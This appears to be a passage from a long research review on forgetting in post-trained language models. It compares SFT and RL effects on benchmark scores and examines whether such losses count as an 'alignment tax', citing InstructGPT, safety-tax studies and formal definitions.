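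The evidence is causal, because subtracting the common shift from the model's internal states eliminated the collapse, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pre-trained language model. The spontaneous recovery is even stronger evidence. The model received no old facts and nobody altered its weights by hand, so the knowledge must have survived. But the experiments tested isolated facts. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, so a similar shift might affect it differently.

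In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) studied more realistic models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each trained by SFT on seven tasks. Across nine other benchmarks, 30 of 126 scores fell by at least three points. To repair the models, they took the difference between the trained and starting weights, split each matrix of differences into components, and discarded those small enough to look like random noise. This recovered an average of 81% of the lost scores and kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task, with no further training.

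Discarding part of the update moves the weights back towards the starting model, so that recovery does not show that the trained models still held the lost abilities. A blend of the starting and trained weights recovered 76%, which is within the margin of error of the filter's result, and kept just as much of the trained skill. The filter had a clearer advantage on benchmarks that SFT had improved, where it kept 73% of the gains and the blend kept 56%. Abro and Tahir did show that much of the damage can be separated from the learning, so a model does not have to give up its old abilities to gain the new one.

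Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. The closest example with reinforcement learning is Lai and colleagues' ReMax model, which lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro only when prompted to reason before answering.

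## Model size, training settings and item-by-item forgetting

Most of the experiments so far measured forgetting as the difference between two average scores, so gains could offset losses. To avoid this, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted the changes question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 public models with the models they were built from, using about 100 groups of questions from MMLU, BBH, MATH-500 and other benchmarks.

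### Counting losses and gains

In this method, forgetting is the share of all questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, and afterwards gets 80 of those 700 wrong but 80 others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, while forgetting and backward transfer are both 8%.

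Guessing accounts for some of these changes. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. With accuracy $a$, lucky guesses then make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions, which is 0.3/3 = 10% in the example. The correction subtracts the share of questions on which a lucky guess would turn into a wrong answer by chance:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\ 0\right)$$

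In this example, the correction for forgetting removes 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, which leaves 5% forgotten. The correction for backward transfer is also 3%, so 5% of the answers are real gains.

The correction doesn't account for questions that a model answers inconsistently. Harmon and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model that gets a question right 60% of the time would go from right to wrong in 24% of comparisons even if training changed nothing. On a four-option test made up of such questions, the correction would remove only 5 of those 24 percentage points. A stricter count, based on questions where repeated runs agreed, gave the same overall pattern, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute levels of forgetting.

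### Losses across different kinds of training

The table shows some of the results after correcting for guessing. The last column is forgetting divided by the share of questions that the starting model answered correctly without guessing, as estimated by the same formula.

| Trained model | Training | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) | Share of known answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
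| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 | 9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, from a base model | 8.7 | 14.3 | 17 |
| s1.1-7B | Reasoning, little data | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Reasoning, much mixed data | 8.4 | 9.7 | 14 |
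| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning, much data on code | 17.7 | 6.7 | 28 |

Instruction tuning here means the general post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, which is much broader than RL on constraints. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by about three points, but the model also lost 8.2% of its answers. Losses were largest in the paper's "culture" (16.5%) and "knowledge" (15.0%) categories. These names are broader than the tests they cover, since "culture" consists of two BBH tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. On mathematics problems that require a written solution, the model lost 2.6% and gained 18.7%. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain from training base models to better instruction following, which makes existing knowledge easier to elicit.

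Reasoning training on a small dataset caused little forgetting, but large datasets gave no consistent result. The range of subjects seems to have mattered more than dataset size. OpenThinker3-7B and the Nemotron code model both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the code model forgot twice as much. Some of its losses were formatting failures, because it often put its answer inside a Python program. When a language model, rather than a fixed rule, extracted the answers, the most extreme results shrank but the overall trends remained.

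Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and RL. This is weak evidence against the controlled comparisons, because the public models also differed in their starting points and data. The paper classifies OpenThinker3 as an SFT model in the main text but as an RL model in the appendix.

Blending the weights of the starting and trained models did not reliably restore lost answers, and the results seemed to depend on how much training had changed the weights. For the first OpenThinker model, training changed the weights by 1.8% of their starting magnitude, and a blend containing 80% of the starting model forgot only 3.6% of the starting model's answers on MMLU. For OpenThinker3, the change was about 20%, and the blends forgot 26% to 34% and often repeated words without reaching an answer. Abro and Tahir's blends may have been more successful because training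 had changed their models' weights less.

### What item counts would add to the instruction experiments

The instruction-RL experiments report only averages. In the Hindsight Instruction Replay experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 383 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (76.6%) both before and after training. It may have solved the same 383 problems, or it may have stopped solving up to 117 of them and started solving an equal number of the 117 it had previously missed.

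The count would also show how precisely the experiment measured the zero change. The paired standard error is 0.6 points with 5 problems lost and 5 gained, but 1.8 points with 40 lost and 40 gained, in which case a real change of two or three points could easily go undetected.

A list of the questions the model got wrong only after training would also help identify causes. Qwen3-4B's 2.4-point fall on MMLU-Pro is a net loss of about 289 correct answers. If most of the new wrong answers lacked a readable final line, the problem would be format. If they were concentrated in questions that need long calculations, shorter responses would be a more likely cause. Researchers would first have to test the starting model twice to see how many answers change without any training.

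### Do larger models forget less?

Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. The larger models answered more questions correctly before training, so forgetting fell more steeply as a share of those correct answers, from 17% to 9%. But in the knowledge category, forgetting was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters and 23.4% at 14 billion. Larger models may also give inconsistent answers to fewer questions, which would lower their measured forgetting even if training affected all sizes equally.

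*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported the opposite, that forgetting became more severe as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models started with higher scores that had further to fall. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Harmon and colleagues' larger models also started with higher scores. The models were also trained differently. The 2023 study trained its models on a series of new tasks, whereas Harmon and colleagues tested finished models, whose developers had presumably chosen training methods that kept general scores high.

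Size alone doesn't protect a model from harsh settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated their SFT experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and again found both catastrophic forgetting and settings that largely avoided it. A model's spare capacity may matter more than its size. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish text, then on Spanish alone. A model that was already close to capacity could learn more Spanish only by losing other knowledge. The instruction experiments don't measure how close their models were to capacity.

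Harmon and colleagues tested no models smaller than 3 billion parameters. The most direct evidence below that size comes from Joshi and colleagues' rerun of GRPO on instructions, which used the same learning rate and batch size for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both models gained almost the same amount on instructions. The smaller model forgot slightly less, but it also started with lower scores and so had less to forget.

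Very small models have learned much less from RL on other tasks. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models separately on five tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and judging grammar. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Model size (billion parameters) | SFT (%) | RL with verifiable rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 32.6 |
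| 3 | 68.6 | 72.7 |
| 8 | 72.7 | 79.7 |

Two of the five tasks have two possible answers and two are multiple-choice, so guessing would average about 30%. After RL, the smallest model scored barely above that. Molavi and colleagues suggest that it rarely produced correct reasoning, which left little to reward.

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, report a similar failure after training Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GRPO for up to 24 hours on one processor. Neither model improved on competition problems. But all 18 final scores are within 0.1 points of the starting scores, which is implausibly close for models whose outputs changed substantially during training. The final test may have used versions of the models that had barely changed, so it is poor evidence about what RL can teach a small model.

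Scarce rewards on harder tasks explain the contrast with instruction training better than model size does. Llama-3.2-1B satisfied 29% of the instruction prompts before training, so GRPO had many successes to reinforce. On harder tasks, a small model may keep its old abilities only because it learns very little, so a small drop in those abilities is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model gained on the trained task.

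### Learning rate and training length

Training settings can easily distort a comparison between SFT and RL, as the unequal learning rates in Chen and colleagues' experiments show. When Joshi and colleagues used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced its score on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points on other abilities. Choosing settings by the new task alone would therefore have led to more forgetting.

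Forgetting seems to depend less on training settings with GRPO than with SFT, at least in some cases. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, trained Qwen2.5-VL to classify photographs at several learning rates and training lengths. GRPO consistently caused minimal forgetting. SFT at high learning rates produced more accurate classification but caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains.

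Other image experiments show that GRPO does not fully prevent forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 20% forgetting after GRPO training on ten classification tasks in sequence. Luo and colleagues argue that the belief that RL resists forgetting rests largely on outdated or overly uniform benchmarks.

A high learning rate can also make GRPO destroy a skill that it rewards. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned by SFT to click, type and navigate on simple web pages. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward for completing the task. The success rates below come from 55 test episodes per training run.

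| Learning rate | KL coefficient | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 49.1 |
| 0.000003 | 0 | 52.7 |
| 0.000005 | 0 | 49.1 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.10 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.00002 | 0.05 | 49.1 |

The gain at the lowest learning rate was two episodes and could be chance. At the two highest rates, the model failed because it wrote invalid output. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, but the model succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as before training. The penalty may have protected the skill by preventing almost any change. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it later also prevented the collapse. Chen and colleagues may have found the penalty mostly unnecessary because their learning rate was already low enough.

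The model had little to learn from GRPO on these tasks. It succeeded 49% of the time when it always chose its most probable token, but 32% to 38% of the time when it sampled its answers, as it does during GRPO. On ten other tasks where sampling worked better, the same GRPO procedure raised success from 20% to as much as 42%.

Some of the damage was confined to particular parts of the model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, success on moderately difficult tasks fell to 11%. Restoring only the attention weights to their starting values raised it to 37%, and restoring only the MLP weights raised it to 40%. Restoring an equally large random set of weights raised it to 19% on average. At the higher learning rate, where the model collapsed completely, restoring a single group of weights never repaired it.

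The thresholds in this experiment don't directly apply to instruction training. Gan and colleagues found no statistically clear harm when the model worked from screenshots instead of page text. Shenfeld and colleagues' GRPO models, trained without a KL penalty, largely kept their older abilities at similar or higher rates.

Marek and colleagues found that very low learning rates reduce forgetting but require many more training steps. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher rate moved an SFT model away from its starting point faster, but the lower rate would eventually have moved it just as far. A low rate therefore offers less protection if the training run is long enough.

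Stopping early isn't a reliable remedy either. Joshi and colleagues observed that catastrophic forgetting begins early in SFT, so fewer passes through the data would not prevent it. A short run at a low learning rate can do more harm than one at a higher rate. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, trained to imitate long reasoning. After one pass, its IFEval score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005, but to 40.5% at 0.00001. At the lower rate, its MMLU-Pro score first fell from 61.8% to 58.6%, then rose to 69.4% after a second pass, while its IFEval score hardly recovered.

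These results make it hard to choose safe settings without testing old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the loss on the new task nor the size of the weight changes during training distinguished harmful settings from safe ones. However, choosing settings with only MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests gave the same result as using all nine categories of ability.

### Low-rank adapters

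LoRA adjusts each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, determines how many numbers training can adjust. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, which has 4 million weights, rank 8 gives 32,000 adjustable numbers and rank 256 gives about a million.

Khan and colleagues trained models on mathematics with RL, using adapter ranks of 8, 64 and 256. Llama-3.2-1B's output entropy fell by 14% at rank 8 and 93% at rank 256, so the smaller adapter changed the model's behaviour much less. Qwen3-0.6B's MATH-500 score collapsed at rank 256 but stayed roughly level at the lower ranks. Using a low rank limited the damage from training, but it also limited how much the models learned.

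Entropy did not always change less at low rank. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it rose by 38% at rank 8 and fell by 32% at rank 256. Khan and colleagues describe a sharp crash in this model's MATH-500 score at rank 256, but their chart covers less than six points, and one standard error is about two points.

The type of forgetting matters too. *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* reports that training fewer parameters or using a low learning rate largely prevented forgetting on unfamiliar images. A different kind of forgetting appeared when familiar images came with unfamiliar text. Adapters did not clearly reduce forgetting in the Deletion Tuning experiments.

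### Which factors the instruction experiments varied

Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of training. The table separates it from comparisons within RL on instructions.

| Factor | Comparisons within instruction-following RL | Evidence from other training |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Joshi and colleagues: 1 and 8 billion parameters at the same settings. Ren and colleagues: 1.5 to 32 billion, with general scores only in a chart | General post-training, reasoning and sequences of SFT tasks |
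| Learning rate | None for RL; Joshi and colleagues varied it only for SFT | GRPO on web tasks and photographs |
| Training length | None that tracks reasoning scores during training | SFT on reasoning and tool use; GRPO on photographs |
| Low-rank adapters | None | RL on mathematics; fine-tuning on images |
| KL penalty | Chen and colleagues: removal mattered only for Llama models | GRPO on web tasks |

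The most important gap in the evidence is the effect of the learning rate, which made a large difference in both SFT and GRPO on other tasks. A suitable test would be to train the same model with GRPO on Chen and colleagues' 13,000 instruction prompts at several learning rates, and count the mathematics problems it newly fails and newly solves at each rate. This would show whether the small drops reported so far depend on low learning rates.

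## Whether these losses amount to an alignment tax

The word "tax" implies that a developer gives up some ability in exchange for better behaviour. It fits poorly if the model would have followed instructions nearly as well and lost much less ability under gentler training settings, as happened in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have used the term since 2021 for several kinds of loss, most of which did not come from training on checkable instructions.

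### From a prompt to InstructGPT

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early definition of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and used the term "tax" for the concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models".

Their simplest method involved no training. Before each request, they put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. With this prompt, smaller models wrote worse Python code, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with no clear effect of model size. Changes in formatting affected these scores much more than the prompt did.

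The prompt did not change the smaller models' parameters, so forgetting cannot explain why they programmed less well. The term "alignment tax" therefore included losses not caused by forgetting from the start.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a tax that did come from training. They trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, starting from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate responses written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked several responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, an RL algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trained each language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

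PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks. To limit the damage, the team added pre-training text to the RL stage and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus a KL penalty. The second part falls if the model gets worse at predicting $z$, a piece of GPT-3's original training text. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of that text for every response in the RL stage.

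The table shows scores for GPT-3, PPO alone, and PPO with the old text mixed in. Each prompt included a few worked examples. HellaSwag measures accuracy, and the other tests score how closely the model's words match a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 → 48.1 → 58.3 | 69.8 → 52.0 → 69.9 |
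| DROP | 25.4 → 21.6 → 23.9 | 35.3 → 27.8 → 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 → 21.7 → 27.7 | 39.9 → 26.6 → 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 → 53.0 → 55.9 | 79.1 → 75.9 → 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into PPO training removed nearly all of the performance loss on SQuADv2 and 60% to 76% of the losses on DROP and translation. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with PPO alone, and preferred the largest model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

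A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for pretraining text. For the smallest model, even a coefficient 100 times the usual value did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the prompts used for RL, while the pretraining text covers much of what the model had learned before.

Ouyang and colleagues warned, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." If alignment makes a model less capable, developers have a reason to release the unaligned one.

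### Whether small models pay more

Anthropic's next study suggested that the tax depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) averaged scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. After RL on human preferences, the smaller models had what the researchers called severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters stayed level when the prompt included worked examples and improved when it didn't, and the researchers called these improvements "alignment bonuses".

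They also give two reasons for caution. People had mostly compared responses written by models with 52 billion parameters, so the preference data suited the largest model best. And the tests listed the answer options in the prompt, a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

InstructGPT shows the opposite pattern. PPO alone lowered the largest model's scores more than the smallest model's on all four benchmarks in the table. On SQuADv2, the largest lost 17.8 points and the smallest lost 10.8. These two studies therefore don't establish that small models lose more.

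Parameter counts from that period are also a poor guide to current models. Askell and colleagues trained theirs on 400 billion tokens, whereas the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes training on 18 trillion. A model with 7 billion parameters today may be more like Bai and colleagues' large models than their small ones.

### Why the older losses do not carry over

In both 2022 studies, the reward came from a learned model of human preference. Lambert calls such a reward at best a proxy for what people want, which makes it easy to optimise too far. The reward also scores the whole response, so training can change tone, length and content together. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their models hedged too much on simple questions because the labelers had been told to reward humility.

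A check for the word "justice" is much narrower. Two responses that contain the word receive the same reward, however long or cautious they are. Training on such checks therefore puts less direct pressure on how a model explains a mathematics problem. It can still do damage, as shown by the keyword-filled responses reported by Pyatkin and colleagues.

The older tests also measured different abilities, and on some of them a change of style could lower the score. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". DROP uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The answer "People aged 25 to 44 ranked second" is correct, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 score is 0.6. A model that learned to answer in full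 sentences could lose 40 points on a question it got right. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how much of the loss came from such answers.

Finally, they measured the loss relative to GPT-3, which had no post-training. In the Hindsight Instruction Replay experiment, developers had already post-trained the models, so the starting scores included any early loss from turning a text predictor into an assistant.

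### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the tax during training. They repeatedly sampled several responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

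They tried early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights and several other remedies. These reduced the losses but also gave up some of the reward. The best compromise came from averaging the weights before training, $\theta_0$, with those after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which keeps the model much closer to its starting point than to its trained state. If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, their formula gives 0.52. They report that setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduced the tax without making the model less aligned.

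Lin and colleagues also tried a separate averaging ratio for each of three groups of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of responses that a judge preferred to GPT-4's also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%, although this increase could be due to chance. If the averaged model is at least as well aligned as the original, some of the original's loss of ability was unnecessary for alignment. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove the whole alignment tax, and Harmon and colleagues later found that it can fail badly when training has changed the weights a lot.

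### The safety tax on reasoning models

Research on reasoning models extended the term to losses in mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SFT to teach s1.1-32B, a much larger model than those considered here, to refuse harmful requests. They trained it with 1,000 examples and five passes through the data. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. The accuracy in the table is an average over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

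| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses but halved reasoning accuracy. The model may have learned to keep its reasoning short on every task, including mathematics. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy far less but left many more harmful responses, so the two results do not show which dataset would sacrifice less accuracy for the same reduction in harmful responses.

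The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. The SafeChain model scores 7.1 points below s1.1-32B but 15.5 points above the Qwen model on which s1.1-32B is based, so a developer who compared only the first and last stages would find a net gain.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but they had tested only SFT. Training on SafeChain lowered GPQA by only one point for a DeepSeek model related to the one that wrote SafeChain's reasoning, and they conjectured that more familiar data might do less harm. Later work supports that idea. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared training a model on another model's responses, on its own earlier responses, and on responses it generates as it trains. Averaged over five model configurations, both safety and reasoning improved in that order. *Beyond SFT* (2025)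 likewise reports that SFT for safety damaged reasoning, while RL improved both safety and reasoning.

### Attempts at a formal definition

Several recent papers define the tax as a difference between two scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safety-trained model's general score from the pre-trained model's. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only a drop in reasoning, measured against the reasoning model before safety training. Both definitions count a loss as tax whatever its cause, even if the cause is a badly chosen learning rate.

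*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) instead holds the level of safety fixed and examines how much capability a given method loses to reach it. This approach would allow a fair comparison of DirectRefusal and SafeChain once both had reached the same rate of harmful responses.

A more ambitious theory comes from Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. It treats training as a shift of limited length $B$ in the model's internal state. Safety increases along one direction and a capability increases along another, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. For a capability change $\Delta_C$, the largest possible safety gain is

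$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Suppose that $B$ is 10 and the angle is 120°, so that the two directions partly oppose each other. The largest safety gain is 10 units, which lowers capability by 5 units. A developer who allows no loss of capability can still gain 8.7 units of safety, so the entire loss comes from gaining the last 1.3.

Young also defines a "tax rate", which for a single capability equals $\cos^2\alpha$. The rate is 0.25 at both 120° and 60°, even though at 60° the largest safety gain would raise capability by 5. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked but does not show whether capability falls. Young takes a rate of 1 to mean that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but under the paper's definitions it could equally mean that both rise together.

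Young's theory splits the rate into a fixed part and a part that shrinks as the model's internal state gains dimensions. The second part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it would fall from 0.05 at 2,000 dimensions to 0.0125 at 8,000. This drop could fit Bai and colleagues' results, but Young did not test the prediction on real models. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* found no set of directions that governs safety alone, so treating safety as a single direction may be too simple.

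### Three conditions for calling a loss a tax

A drop in score should count as an alignment tax only if it exceeds the noise, reflects lost ability rather than a change in answer format, and occurs in every model that follows instructions equally well.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows how to test the first two. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B in eight runs with a form of DPO on questions about company filings. Following an analysis plan fixed in advance, Yuan counted an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within five points of zero. This is stricter than finding no significant drop, because a small, noisy test can miss a large loss.

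The task of extracting facts from a filing passed, with an average score change of −0.6 points. The task of writing requests to software tools failed because the interval around its −3.5-point change extended too far. Scores for sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points.

Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score did not change after Hindsight Instruction Replay. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −3.1 to +3.1 points, so by the same standard, this result rules out a five-point loss in that trained model but not a three-point loss.

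Yuan's extraction task also shows why format matters. Partway through training, accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% because the model often gave the right section of the filing in a form that strict scoring rejected, such as "1" for "Item 1". When the scoring program accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. The 30-point fall in sorting questions remained under this fairer scoring.

Checking whether an equally obedient model avoids the loss requires more than one trained model. Suppose that a starting model obeys 60% of prompts and that three developers train it differently:

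| Model | Prompts obeyed (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 75 |
| A | 80 | 68 |
| B | 80 | 74 |
| C | 90 | 70 |

Model A lost seven points in mathematics, while Model B follows instructions just as well and lost only one, so at least six points of A's loss are due to how its developer trained it. B and C lie on the trade-off frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. C's five-point loss could be an alignment tax, since no other model in the table follows instructions as well.

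In Joshi and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO came within about one point of the instruction-following gain that SFT achieved at the original settings, with less than a tenth of SFT's loss on other tasks, so almost all of that loss was avoidable.

A frontier includes only the models that someone has trained, and a better method could move it. Experiments can therefore show that a loss is not a tax, but they can't prove that it is one. At most, they can show that the loss occurs with the best known method.

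No reported loss after RL on instructions has met all three conditions for an alignment tax. Qwen3-4B's 2.4-point fall on MMLU-Pro probably exceeds the noise, but nobody has checked whether the answer format caused it or looked for a version that follows instructions equally well without the loss. VerIF's higher scores on grade-school mathematics suggest an alignment bonus instead. Ren and colleagues' scores don't settle the question because their training also rewarded correct answers to mathematics and science problems.

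### For and against the term

The case for keeping the term is that it prompts developers to look for losses they might otherwise miss. DirectRefusal cut harmful responses to 0.8%, which would sound like a success if a report left out the reasoning scores. Ouyang and colleagues' point about incentives also holds even if the loss was avoidable, because developers choose between models that exist.

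Calling these losses an alignment tax can presuppose what researchers need to test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause. That definition rules out safety training without a tax before anyone tests for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall. The comparisons between SFT and on-policy training support this advice, because much of the apparent conflict disappeared when the training method changed.

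But on-policy training does not always avoid the loss. PPO trains on the model's current responses, and the largest InstructGPT model still lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) state that RL for safety often makes models forget general abilities. They restrict each update to directions that should not affect those abilities. According to Young's account of their results, most benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, but mathematics and coding were exceptions. "Capability cost" would be a more neutral name for any measured loss, leaving "tax" for the loss that remains after a serious search for better methods.

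### Whether obeying a word limit is alignment

Ouyang and colleagues would partly agree that training a model to follow instructions counts as alignment. They define alignment as acting on a user's intentions, which include explicit instructions, so writing 600 words for a user who asked for 200 would be a failure of alignment. Their labelers also recorded whether each response met the constraints in its prompt.

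Passing a check is weaker evidence of alignment than satisfying a user. Askell and colleagues say a helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, and a model that gives only a list of ingredients when asked for a tiramisu recipe has not done that. Following instructions also does not make a model harmless. When a prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model, which followed instructions better than GPT-3, had a toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

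The worry about adoption also applies less to format constraints. Refusing harmful requests mainly protects other people, so a developer may be tempted to skip that training if it makes the product weaker. But customers want a model that can keep to a word limit or produce valid JSON, so a developer has a commercial reason to teach these skills even if the model gets somewhat worse at mathematics. Such a loss is closer to an ordinary trade-off between two product features than to the problem Ouyang and colleagues had in mind.
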